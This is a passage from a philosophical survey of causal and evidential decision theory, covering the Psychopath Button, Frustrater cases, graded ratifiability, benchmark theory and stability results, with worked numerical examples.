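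Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on what else is available. When the only alternative is B, a causal theorist expects to press A, so she should be confident that she is a psychopath. With the figures above and a fee of 1, A is then worth −80 and B −81. When the alternative is to do nothing, she becomes undecided, and at the equilibrium A is worth 0. Her preferences at any one time are consistent. If her credence that she is a psychopath stayed at 0.05, she would rank A first, B second and doing nothing last. If it stayed at 0.9, she would rank doing nothing first, then A, then B.

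I think this reply succeeds, but it offers Egan little support, because Schwarz uses it to defend being undecided about the button rather than refraining from pressing it.

### Choosing an intention

A different defence changes what counts as an option. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that the problem disappears if decision theory evaluates decisions instead of acts. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, similarly treats options as intentions. One reason, which he takes from Brian Hedden, is that people can be wrong about which acts they can perform but generally know which decisions they can make.

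In Bales's version of the case, Lil can press a button that deactivates all androids. She thinks there is only a 1% chance that she is an android, but she knows that androids have self-destructive tendencies and that hardly any human would press the button. Ridding the world of androids is worth 5 to her and her death is worth −100, so intending to press has a U-value of 4. Once she has formed this intention, she is 99% sure that she is an android. Keeping the intention is now worth −94, and dropping it is worth 0.

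Lil then intends to refrain, which makes pressing look attractive again. To stop her from endlessly changing her mind, Bales proposes a rule about when to reconsider. A rational person reconsiders an intention if much more seems to be at stake than when she formed it, but not if much less does. For example, someone who resolved while sober not to drive home drunk should not reconsider after a few beers merely because a taxi is inconvenient. Lil should reconsider her intention to press, because her life now seems to be at stake, but not her intention to refrain, because she stands to lose only the benefit of a world without androids. So she refrains, which is what Egan wanted. If she can foresee all this, she has no reason to intend to press in the first place, since she would only waste effort on changing her mind.

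Unlike Joyce, Bales can say that a rational agent will not press, but this conclusion depends largely on the rule about reconsidering. Once Lil decides to refrain, pressing again has the higher U-value, and she refrains only because she does not reconsider. Bales himself considers a competing rule, that people should not reconsider in response to changes they foresaw. Lil could foresee that intending to press would make her think she was an android, so his defence works only if the stakes matter more than the foresight. The stakes must also be unequal. If killing the psychopaths were worth 100 to Paul instead of 10, the stakes would be similar on both sides, and the first rule would allow him to keep an intention to press.

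### Ratifiable options first

Other philosophers would rather change the theory. Egan considers a rule called *lexical ratificationism*, under which an agent chooses a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise chooses the option with the highest V-value. The smoker may then smoke, because smoking is her only ratifiable option, and Paul must refrain, because he has no ratifiable option and refraining has the higher V-value.

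Anil Gupta's *three-option smoking lesion* is a counterexample to the rule. An agent can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke, and her choice indicates which medical condition she has. People who choose cigars would do slightly better with cigarettes, and people who choose cigarettes would do slightly better with cigars, but both groups would do terribly if they didn't smoke. People who choose not to smoke are best off not smoking. Not smoking is therefore the only ratifiable option, so the rule requires it.

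Suppose each kind of smoker gets 9 from her own choice, 10 from the other product and −90 from not smoking, while a non-smoker gets 9 from not smoking and 8 from either product. If the agent is 98% confident that she will smoke, and thinks cigars and cigarettes equally likely, then each product has a U-value of about 9.5 and not smoking has a U-value of about −88. Joyce says it would be crazy for someone with a strong urge to smoke to abstain just because abstaining is ratifiable.

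*Problems for Decision Theories* (2008), a blog post on Egan's paper, defends the rule. If only the final decision is evidence of the medical condition, an initial urge to smoke is not. Anyone who decides not to smoke because of the rule then has strong evidence that abstaining is best for her. Egan replied that we should also be able to use a decision theory to judge when to criticise other people, and that it would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker she should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed her. The post answers that nobody can give a smoker such advice until she has chosen.

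An obvious patch turns the rule into EDT. It readmits any option whose V-value is at least as high as that of every ratifiable option, then picks the remaining option with the highest V-value. The option with the highest V-value overall always qualifies, so the patched rule always picks it and therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood's own solution combines conditional credences, as in EDT, with a different measure of value. In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo wishes that he lived in better times, and Gandalf tells him that all he can decide is what to do with the time he has. Bassett (2015), in *A critique of benchmark theory*, states the principle that Wedgwood draws from this: the merits of an act in a given state depend only on how it compares with the other acts in that state. Benchmark theory therefore measures each outcome against a benchmark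 for its state. In the simplest version, the benchmark B(k) is the average utility of all the options in state k, and the theory recommends the option with the highest score:

Score(a) = Σ C(k given a) × (v(a, k) − B(k))

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always $500 above the benchmark and taking one box is always $500 below it, so the theory recommends two boxes. For Paul, the benchmark is −45 if he is a psychopath and 5 if he is not. Then:

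Score(press) = 0.9 × (−45) + 0.1 × 5 = −40

Score(refrain) = 0.04 × 45 + 0.96 × (−5) = −3

So benchmark theory fits the common intuition in both cases, but Schwarz raises problems for it in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. Suppose Paul has a third option, worth −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he is not, and taking it would be no evidence about whether he is one. Nobody would want this option, but adding it lowers the benchmark to −100 for psychopaths and 0 for everyone else. Pressing now scores 10 and refraining only 4, so Paul should press, according to the theory. The same is true in the original two-option case if success is worth 100 instead of 10, although pressing still has a V-value of −71.

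Wedgwood suggests leaving "insane" options out of the average, including any that another option dominates. Schwarz responds with a case in which benchmark theory itself recommends a dominated option. You can press a red button, a green button or neither, and you are confident that your twin will choose as you do. Pressing neither pays $60 whatever your twin does. Pressing green pays at most $55, and nothing if your twin presses it too, yet benchmark theory scores green highest. Removing dominated options beforehand prevents this result, but it is hard to justify removing them if the theory's own principle ranks one of them first. Rachael Briggs noticed that the terrible third option would still distort the average if it were the best one in some extremely unlikely state, because nothing would then dominate it.

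### Hedging between theories

People's intuitions may reflect uncertainty about which theory is correct. Nozick later suggested giving both causal and evidential reasoning some weight in every decision. He took the weights to measure the legitimate force of each principle, but they can also represent a person's credences in the two theories. On that reading, she should average the values the theories assign to each option, as she would under any other uncertainty.

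Suppose Paul has credence e in EDT and 1 − e in CDT. At the start, pressing is worth 5 according to CDT and −80 according to EDT, so he should refrain if e is more than about 0.06. Once he has settled on refraining, pressing is worth 6 according to CDT, and the threshold rises to about 0.07. For the smoker from the first section, smoking is better by 1 according to CDT and worse by 5 according to EDT, so she should smoke if her credence in EDT is below about 0.17. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in EDT would therefore smoke and refuse to press, which matches both of the common intuitions.

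The same person would take one box in Newcomb's problem. EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours two by only $1,000, so a credence in EDT of little more than 0.001 is enough to make her take one. A convinced causal theorist may see this as a reason not to hedge, though it might also explain why so many people are drawn to one box. Someone who hedges would also have to be sure that the two theories measure value on the same scale, and she may be uncertain about how to hedge as well as which theory is true. In some examples, the recommendation switches each time a higher level of uncertainty is taken into account. Hedging does show that the intuition about Paul is compatible with CDT, because a person can believe that CDT is probably right and still think it unwise to stake her life on it.

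### A small chance of pressing

The question for a causal theorist who does not hedge is how much a 7% inclination to press conflicts with the intuition. Schwarz suggests that a person who cannot rationally decide on either option may leave the choice to a mental process she does not control. If that process follows Paul's inclinations, he has a 7% chance of pressing and about a 6% chance of pressing and dying. Ahmed objects that someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to be so confident that he will take one of them, and seems to have given up his agency. Schwarz answers that a person who has picked one of two equally good options can be sure what she will do and still be indifferent. He also accepts that people may have less agency in such cases.

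Joyce would let Paul press, just as he lets the man in Damascus pick either city. At the equilibrium, Paul thinks it 10% likely that pressing would be a mistake and 90% likely that refraining would be. The first mistake would leave him 90 worse off and the second 10, so his expected loss is 9 either way. If he does press, he will immediately become 90% confident that he has killed himself, but Joyce thinks Paul cannot treat this as decisive beforehand, because he does not yet have the evidence that pressing would give him.

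Some of the intuition may come from imagining a different problem. With the credences above, refraining becomes ratifiable if dying is worth −240 or less, and CDT then tells Paul to refrain from the start. So anyone who thinks death is more than 24 times as bad as a world without psychopaths would be good is imagining a case in which the two theories agree. Egan could restore the disagreement by lowering Paul's credence that he is a psychopath given that he refrains. If that credence is only 0.001 and death is worth −990, neither option is ratifiable, and the equilibrium is a 1% inclination to press. The worse death is, the closer a causal theorist can come to saying that Paul will refrain. But as long as refraining is unratifiable, neither Joyce nor Schwarz can say that it is the only rational choice.

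## The Frustrater, where a sure $40 competes with two boxes

Joyce and Schwarz can at least say that Paul will probably refrain, but Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) is meant to be a case in which CDT forbids the sensible option outright. It is Death in Damascus with free travel, except that the man can also pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes, and Death cannot predict how the coin will land.

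Suppose that survival is worth 10, the fee for tossing the coin is 1, and Death always foresees a direct choice of city. Going straight to either city has a V-value of 0 and tossing the coin has one of 4, so EDT recommends paying for the toss. The U-values of the two cities add up to 10 whatever the man believes about Death's whereabouts, so at least one of them is 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the toss, which is worth only 4.

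In a reply that Ahmed quotes in his later paper *Frustration and Delay*, Joyce considers a man who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. The man believes he already has an even chance of surviving wherever he goes, so paying the fee would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, asks what else Death can foresee. If the man cannot decide between the cities, something must still break the tie. If Death cannot foresee the tie-break either, an undecided man survives half the time without paying anything. The case is harder if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. An undecided man then expects to die, so any choice looks better to him than staying undecided. But once he is sure that he will toss the coin, going straight to either city looks better by the amount of the fee, so he has no equilibrium.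 Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and asks us to imagine that the fee is the man's arms. A man who is sure he will toss the coin thinks he could go to Aleppo instead, with the same chance of survival, and keep his arms. Perhaps people favour the coin only because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that neither city is.

### Forty dollars or a box

Spencer and Wells replace the coin with a sure payment. In their *Frustrater*, an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes are opaque and hold $100 between them. Yesterday a reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put all $100 in box B if he predicted she would take A, and all of it in A if he predicted she would take B. If he predicted she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The agent knows all this.

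| | He predicted A | He predicted B | He predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Let a, b and e be her credences in the three predictions. Then:

U(A) = 100 × b + 50 × e

U(B) = 100 × a + 50 × e

U(A) + U(B) = 100 × (a + b + e) = 100

The U-values of the two boxes add up to 100, so at least one box has a U-value of 50 or more, which is higher than the envelope's 40. If the Frustrater is never wrong, the V-values are 0 for each box and 40 for the envelope. Spencer and Wells think the agent must take the envelope.

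Gradual deliberation doesn't help CDT here. The agent loses all inclination to take the envelope and ends up evenly divided between the boxes, valuing each at $50. She then opens one and almost certainly finds it empty. Choosing a box by an unforeseeable coin toss really would be worth $50, so Spencer and Wells assume that she cannot randomise, or that the Frustrater would notice if she did and punish her severely.

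The Frustrater also has an everyday version. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which changes from day to day. She thinks other commuters reason as she does, so whichever highway she picks is probably the crowded one.

### Two-boxing without dominance

Many causal theorists would answer that taking the envelope is another version of taking one box. Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, disagree. They argue against dominance with the *Semi-Frustrater*, in which the agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box he expects her not to choose and nothing in the other. She gets an extra $5 for pressing with her right hand. But the predictor scanned only half her brain, so he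 is right 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed ones.

Pressing white with the right hand is $5 better than pressing white with the left, wherever the $100 is, and the same goes for black. So each right-handed option dominates a left-handed one. The V-values are:

V(right hand, either button) = 0.1 × 105 + 0.9 × 5 = 15

V(left hand, either button) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

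Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, although this means choosing a dominated option.

They deny that this commits them to taking one box. Like Lewis, they say one-boxers get rich because the predictor puts more money in front of them. But in the Semi-Frustrater, left-handers and right-handers all have the same $105 in front of them, so if the left-handers leave with more, the reason must be how they choose.

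In place of dominance, they propose two conditions for when a fact can guide a choice. The agent must be able to know that a particular option would turn out best, and she must still be able to know this on the supposition that she chooses it. When both conditions hold, she is rationally required to take that option. They hold in Newcomb's problem, because deciding to take both boxes does not make her doubt that both are worth more than one. They fail in the Semi-Frustrater, because as soon as she settles on the white button with her right hand, she has reason to think that the money is in the black box.

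A one-boxer could deny that the objectively best option is the one that would in fact pay most. Ahmed suggested to Spencer and Wells an alternative standard that considers only facts about which the agent's choice provides no evidence. Spencer and Wells object that this standard counts the $40 envelope as objectively best even when box A contains the $100.

If someone disconnects the black button, pressing white with the right hand beats the only alternative in every state, and even Spencer and Wells say that she must do it. So on their view, whether using the left hand is rational depends on what else she could do. Spencer (2019) points out in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* that no theory can deliver both verdicts if, like U and V, it scores each option without considering the alternatives.

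### Versions spread over time

CDT can recommend the envelope if the choice comes in stages. Suppose the agent must first take the envelope or give it up, and picks a box only if she gives it up. She expects whichever box she picks to be empty, so the envelope now has the higher U-value. Spencer and Wells mention this sequence but regard it as a different problem. The verdict changes because CDT treats her later choice as something for her to predict, using conditional credences.

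Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses the same feature to criticise CDT. In *Two Rooms*, an agent who enters Room 1 gets $35, and an agent who enters Room 2 faces the Frustrater. She can be sure of getting $40 in Room 2 by taking the envelope. But if she knows that she always maximises U, she knows that she will take a box instead. With a nearly perfect Frustrater, entering Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her, so she takes the $35. A less reliable Frustrater can have the same effect. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.4 that all the money is in A, 0.4 that it is all in B and 0.2 that he split it, and that she expects to find the full box only 20% of the time when one is full. Then:

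U(Room 2) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

This violates what Spencer calls the *Guaranteed Principle*. He argues that a rational agent always prefers a decision in which she knows that some option would pay a given sum to one in which every option pays less, because extra options cannot hurt someone who is sure to choose well. The principle doesn't apply to people who expect to choose badly, and Spencer thinks that a committed causal theorist is such a person. She is right to stay out of Room 2, given what she would do there, and her mistake is being disposed to take a box. Spencer doesn't base his argument on the $5 she loses, because he thinks that some other sequences of choices can exploit a perfectly rational agent.

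A causal theorist could try to evaluate whole plans. Entering Room 2 and then taking the more promising box has a U-value of at least 50, which is more than 35. Spencer answers that nobody can choose such a plan all at once, because at the doors the agent can only choose a room.

In Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, one of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other is empty. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already detected which of two signatures she has. Her signature makes her very likely to end up with a particular box, and the million is in the other box. Accepting the $1,000 doesn't affect her signature, the contents of the boxes, or which box she will eventually take, and it gives her no evidence about any of them.

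Suppose that she has a 99% chance of ending up with the box her signature indicates. Then:

U(accept the $1,000) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000

U(A now) + U(B now) = 1,000,000

One of the boxes is therefore worth at least $500,000 to her now. Under CDT she should turn down the $1,000, as she should whenever the signatures are more than 50.1% reliable. Yet if she accepted the money, she would face the same boxes with the same credences and be $1,000 richer. Under CDT, the value of a box she takes now depends on her credence that it is full, while the value of a box she will take later depends on how often people like her end up with the full one.

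This argument doesn't depend on the Guaranteed Principle or on the assumption that she will follow CDT later. Joyce's reply about the coin doesn't apply to it, because if she delays, she gets the same gambles she has now plus a bonus. Ahmed points out the irony that two-boxers have always defended their choice by saying that it would be foolish to turn down a free $1,000.

### Graded ratifiability

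Someone who wants to take both of Newcomb's boxes and also the Frustrater's envelope needs a new theory. Requiring a ratifiable option is not enough, since the Frustrater has none. If the agent settles on the envelope, she expects to find $50 in either box. But her regret would be much smaller than if she had settled on a box, and *graded ratifiability* makes use of the difference. Write R(x, y) for the amount by which she expects x to beat y, on the supposition that she chooses x:

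R(x, y) = Σ C(k given x) × (v(x, k) − v(y, k))

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow prefers x to y if R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x). He thinks a choice can bring two kinds of news, about how good things already are and about how much the chosen act will improve them. EDT takes account of both kinds and CDT of neither. Gallow thinks an agent should consider only the second.

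| Problem | Option x | Option y | R(x, y) | R(y, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Death in Damascus, uneven | Stay | Leave | −7 | −9 |
| Psychopath Button | Refrain | Press | −6 | −80 |
| Frustrater | Envelope | Either box | −10 | −40 |

Option x wins in every row, so the theory gives the same answer as the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem and the same answer as Egan about the button. Its verdicts don't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option, so they stay the same while she deliberates.

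With more than two options, the comparisons may not produce an overall winner. In the Semi-Frustrater, each right-handed press beats the left-handed press of the same button by 10 but loses to the left-handed press of the other button by 70, so every option loses to another. Podgorski's *Tournament decision theory* (2022) treats a decision as a tournament in which the options compete in pairs and the overall results determine the winner. David James Barnett, who gave graded ratifiability its name in 2022, defends a theory similar to Gallow's. Gallow accepts that his version will occasionally favour a dominated option, and counts this as a virtue where the dominated option seems rational. Another worry is that such a theory may forbid an option that the agent knows to be best.

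### Spencer's pluralism

Spencer's own solution changes how finely the agent divides the possibilities into states. A way of dividing them is called a *partition*. In the finest one he considers, each state specifies the laws of nature and the whole of history up to the moment of choice. Leaving out the most recent history produces coarser partitions. The coarsest leaves out everything, so it has just one state. On any partition, an option's value is:

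Value of a = Σ C(k) × V(a and k)

V(a and k) is the utility the agent expects if she takes a in state k. This formula gives U on the finest partition and V on the coarsest.

An option is *stably best* on a partition if it has the highest value there both on the agent's present credences and on the supposition that she chooses it. Spencer's rule is to choose an option that is stably best on the finest partition that has one. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stably best on the finest partition of all. In the Frustrater, no option is stably best on a partition detailed enough to specify the contents of the boxes, because choosing either box makes the other look better and choosing the envelope makes both look better. If the states instead leave out the prediction and everything after it, the only information they contain about the boxes is how reliable the Frustrater is. Each box is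 then worth about $0, and the envelope is stably best at $40.

The rationale for the rule is similar to the one Spencer and Wells gave for two-boxing. An agent can choose an option because it scores highest only if it still scores highest once she has chosen it. Spencer thinks that, among the scores that can guide her this way, she should use the one that best promotes what she values, and he suspects that the finest of them always does. He tested the idea by simulating 15,000 random decisions with sixteen states and four options, and recorded the U-value of the option that each partition favoured. Relative to an average of 1 for the finest partition, the coarser ones averaged 0.978, 0.969, 0.965 and 0.964. Because the results were measured in U, the finest partition was bound to come first, so only the order of the others counts as evidence.

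A simpler rule would use U when some option is stably best by it and V otherwise. Spencer explains why he wants the intermediate partitions with the case of the *Meta-Frustrater*, who has two minions. One predicts correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%, whichever hand the agent uses. The Meta-Frustrater assigned her the more accurate minion if he foresaw that she would use her right hand, and the minion then predicted her choice of box. The V-values are the same as in the Semi-Frustrater, 15 for the right hand and 50 for the left. But here, using her left hand is only evidence that she faces the less accurate minion. Whichever minion she faces, she would do $5 better with her right hand. Spencer's theory recommends the right hand because it is stably best on a partition that specifies the minion but not the contents of the boxes. He concedes that his theory would recommend the left hand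 if the minions had made their predictions before the Meta-Frustrater made his, and that he isn't sure whether the order should matter.

### A test for both repairs

In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two puzzles and find that neither repair works. Their *Newcomb Frustrater* offers four options: box A, box B, an envelope for free, or the same envelope for $20. The envelope contains at least $40, and the boxes hold at least $200 between them. One predictor distributes the $200 as the Frustrater would, treating the free and paid envelope options as the same choice. A second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and $40 to each box if he predicts that the agent will pay.

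| | They predicted A | They predicted B | They predicted the free envelope | They predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Borchert and Spencer think that anyone who accepts both original intuitions should take the free envelope. Paying for it is like taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since the extra $40 is either there already or not. Taking A or B is like taking a box from the Frustrater. But none of the obvious theories recommends the free envelope. If the predictors are never wrong, the V-values are 0 for each box, 40 for the free envelope and 60 for paying, so EDT recommends paying. By U, the free envelope is always 20 better than paying, but one of the boxes is at least 60 better still.

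A compromise between U and V fails too. Suppose that the agent gives V a weight of w and U a weight of 1 − w, as in Nozick's proposal for combining the theories. Compared with the free envelope:

Lead of the better box ≥ 60 × (1 − w) − 40 × w = 60 − 100 × w

Lead of paying = 20 × w − 20 × (1 − w) = 40 × w − 20

Some box beats the free envelope whenever w is below 0.6, and paying beats it whenever w is above 0.5. Every weight falls in at least one of these ranges. (A single fixed weight already had trouble with the original pair of cases, since choosing the Frustrater's envelope requires a w above 0.2, far more than a two-boxer can allow.)

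Gallow's theory recommends taking a box once the two boxes contain more than $160 in total. In the original Frustrater, R(envelope, A) is 40 − 50 = −10 and R(A, envelope) is 0 − 40 = −40, so the envelope wins by 30. If the boxes hold $200 between them, R(envelope, A) drops to 40 − 100 = −60 while R(A, envelope) is still −40, so the box wins by 20. (Borchert and Spencer swap the two options' labels in this calculation but draw the right conclusion.) This is a serious problem for anyone who adopted the theory to justify taking the envelope, because a person who takes a box still finds nothing in it, however much money is in the other.

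Spencer's pluralism handles the doubled boxes correctly but recommends paying $20 for the envelope. No option is stably best on a partition that specifies whether the envelope contains the extra $40, because any such partition also specifies too much about the boxes. That leaves only coarser partitions, on which paying is stably best. If one predictor had filled the envelope and the other the boxes, with the same sums, the theory would have recommended the free envelope. It is hard to see why someone who cares only about money should care how the predictors divided the work.

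Borchert and Spencer do not discuss Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which passes the test. The average payoff is $65 in each of the first three states and $105 in the last. The free envelope therefore scores 40 − 65 = −25, paying scores 60 − 105 = −45, and each box scores −65. But Schwarz's objection about adding a terrible option still applies.

### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suspects that the envelope appeals to people simply because it is safe. Lara Buchak's theory, which a causal theorist can adopt, lets an agent be averse to risk in utility itself. It values an option by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility, but if r(p) = p², uncertain improvements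 count for less.

Suppose that the agent has a credence of 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box. Taking box A then gives her a 0.75 chance of at least $50 and a 0.25 chance of $100. So:

Ordinary value of A = 50 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.25 = 50

Risk-weighted value of A = 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

The same is true of B, so she prefers the $40. A causal theorist who thinks such risk aversion is rational can therefore take the envelope, but one who thinks it irrational can dismiss the intuition, as she would dismiss the preference for safety in other well-known puzzles.

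Solomon admits that this makes the envelope permissible for some agents but not compulsory for all. Suppose a moderately risk-averse agent is 90% sure that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and divides the other 10% evenly between the boxes. Each box then has a risk-weighted value of about 45, more than the envelope's 40, so once she decides to take the envelope she will start to prefer a box. With a 90% accurate Frustrater, her deliberation ends with an 85% inclination towards the envelope and about 7% towards each box. Solomon thinks this is close enough to the intuition. He also thinks it deals with Two Rooms, since an agent who will take the envelope has no reason to avoid Room 2. That is true if she is certain to take it. If she expects to act on the inclinations just described, the risk-weighted value of Room 2 is only about 30, and she will still prefer the $35.

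Risk aversion makes no difference in Dicing with Death if the man thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, because going to Damascus, going to Aleppo and tossing the coin all give him an even chance of dying. Solomon takes this as a sign that the explanation is not too broad, but it also means that the explanation does not address Ahmed's original case.

### Unspecific evidence

A causal theorist can also deny that CDT recommends a box. The agent may know from the Frustrater's record how likely each prediction is given each choice, but have no evidence that supports a precise unconditional credence in any prediction. If she should not have such a credence, the boxes have no U-values, and CDT makes no recommendation about them.

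This reply still allows two-boxing, since taking both boxes has the higher U-value whatever credence the agent adopts. In the Frustrater, some box beats the envelope on every credence, but which box does so depends on the credence, so this is not enough to rule the envelope out. Suppose one box contains $9, and one of two others contains $10 and the other nothing. Some box is better than the $9, but a person who doesn't know which one it is should take the $9. The agent could also adopt a cautious rule for imprecise credences and compare the lowest U-value each option might have. If her evidence rules nothing out, the lowest U-value is 0 for each box and 40 for the envelope, so the rule favors the envelope.

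The reply's weak point is its claim that she has no evidence about the prediction. If she has any idea what she is going to do, she can infer from the Frustrater's record what he probably predicted. Defenders of the reply answer that it would be perverse to choose B because she is likely to choose A, and that she shouldn't base a decision on credences that shift whenever she changes her mind. But Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus and the Psychopath Button relies on such credences, so a causal theorist who rejects them here needs another account of those cases.

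## May you take the option you know to be best?

Death and the Frustrater both punish the choice they foresee. A predictor can instead reward the choice it foresees, so that an option looks better to an agent the more confident she is that she will take it. Hare and Hedden (2015) name these two situations in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*. A decision is *self-frustrating* if the agent knows that, whichever of two options she takes, the other would have been better, and *self-reinforcing* if she knows that the other would have been worse.

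Gallow gives a simple self-reinforcing case in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*. Amelia must take one of two envelopes, a or b. Her fairy godfather put $1 in a if he predicted she would take a, and $2 in b if he predicted she would take b. He left the other envelope empty, and she is certain that he predicted correctly.

| | He predicted a | He predicted b |
|---|---|---|
| Take a | $1 | $0 |
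| Take b | $0 | $2 |

Let p be Amelia's credence that she will take a. It is also her credence that he predicted a, so:

U(a) = p

U(b) = 2 × (1 − p)

CDT requires a when p, her probability that she will take a, is above two thirds, and b when it is below. For example, if she is 80% sure that she will take a, then a is worth $0.80 and b only $0.40. EDT requires b whatever she expects, since V(a) is 1 and V(b) is 2. Graded ratifiability also requires b whatever she expects, because a is worth only $1 more than b supposing she takes a, while b is worth $2 more than a supposing she takes b.

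Gradual deliberation doesn't make CDT agree with them. In Death in Damascus it leads the man to the same equilibrium wherever he starts, but it strengthens whatever leaning Amelia has. By Joyce's rule for revising credences, a p of 0.7 rises to 0.73 and then 0.79, on its way to 1, while a p of 0.6 falls to 0.53 and then 0.39. Arntzenius can avoid this dependence on the starting point because he thinks some equilibria are better than others. If the best is the one with the highest expected payoff, Amelia should end up certain that she will take b.

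### Permissions and prohibitions that do not last

CDT permits the man in Damascus to take an option only until he expects to take it. Amelia faces a prohibition that she cannot break, because CDT forbids her to take a while she expects to take b, but requires a if she becomes confident that she is taking it.

In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow thinks that a permission is not genuine if it disappears whenever someone uses it, and he finds it just as unnatural for an irrational choice to become rational because someone makes it. Spencer objects only to such permissions. His pluralism avoids them by requiring an option to be stably best, but it includes prohibitions that depend on what the agent expects to do.

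He defends them with *Three Shells*, a case with the same structure as Gupta's choice between cigars, cigarettes and not smoking. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells, and the agent may take one.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Take B | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take C | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Shell A is the only ratifiable option. Spencer thinks that an agent who is confident she will take A must take it, since she is confident that the other shells are empty, and that an agent who is not confident she will take A must not take it. If she thinks B and C equally likely, the threshold is a credence of about 0.66 that she will take A. It is hard to disagree with him about an agent who is nearly sure that she will take B or C, because by taking A she would probably get nothing and miss out on $9 or $10.

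The same dependence can arise from what an agent values, even if she has no doubts about the facts. Some philosophers hold that only the well-being of actual people counts. Suppose that someone who accepts this must choose which of two embryos to fertilise, and that either would develop into a person with a good life. Gallow points out that her decision is self-reinforcing, because whichever embryo she chooses, only the interests of the resulting person will count. *Tournament decision theory* gives a similar example about adoption, and argues that if the ethical and practical cases share a problem, they probably share a solution. A rule for Amelia would then have to make sense in ethics too.

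### What steady advice costs

Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it can rank all of an agent's options using only their payoffs and her credences in the states given each choice, so that her predictions about herself make no difference. EDT is stable, and so is graded ratifiability when there are two options. But he proves that stable theories conflict with a version of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. In this version, if two options lead to the same outcome in a state that the agent cannot influence, she may ignore that state when she compares them.

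His method of proof also applies to Amelia's choice. Suppose that if the godfather foresees that she will take b, he tosses a coin and puts $2 in b only if it lands heads. Each envelope now has an expected value of $1 on the supposition that she takes it and $0 on the supposition that she takes the other. If she is neutral about risk, a stable theory must treat the envelopes alike. But if he tossed the coin and it landed tails, both envelopes are empty, so by the sure-thing principle she may ignore that possibility, which leaves her original choice. A stable theory that obeys the principle must therefore let her take either envelope in the original case. EDT and graded ratifiability do not allow this.

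CDT obeys the principle because setting tails aside also changes p, the probability Amelia gives to taking b. In the case with the coin, CDT requires a if p is above one half. If p is one half, setting tails aside raises it to two thirds, which is the threshold in the original case.

Gallow's general result needs two further assumptions. The first is that a stable theory, when advising someone who is risk-neutral, treats a sure sum the same as a gamble with an equal expected value. The second is that this person can disregard any option whose best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. Both are hard to deny, so anyone who wants stable advice has to give up the sure-thing principle, as Gallow is willing to do.

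### Spencer's principle

In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, Spencer (2023) argues that graded ratifiability also conflicts with a platitude about knowledge: if an agent knows that she will take a certain option, and knows that it is better than every alternative, then it is permissible for her to take it. "Better" here means that the option would in fact turn out better, whatever she might have expected.

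Suppose Amelia knows she will take a. She also knows that her godfather predicted correctly, so she can work out that a contains $1 and b contains nothing. By Spencer's principle she may take a, but graded ratifiability forbids it.

This should not alarm evidentialists. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may know that she will take both boxes and that doing so will get her $1,000 more than taking one would. EDT still forbids her to take both, so evidentialists already reject the principle, at least on this reading of "better". Spencer aims his argument at people who agree with him about Newcomb's problem but want a theory whose advice does not shift.

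Gallow is one of them, and he accepts that graded ratifiability and the principle are incompatible. He grants that Amelia knows what she will do. If she has firmly decided on a, and has always carried out her firm decisions, she has excellent evidence that she will take a, whether or not that is rational. He rejects the principle, and argues that Spencer and orthodox causal theorists have to reject it too.

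### Casey's long shot

Casey must choose between envelopes c and d. His fairy godmother put $1 in c if she predicted c, and a much larger sum in d if she predicted d. She left the other envelope empty, and Casey knows that she predicted correctly. He also knows that he will take c, but he is not absolutely certain of it. His credence that he will take c is 1 − ε, where ε is a very small number, and the prize for taking d is $1/ε. So:

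U(c) = (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε

U(d) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × (1/ε) = 1

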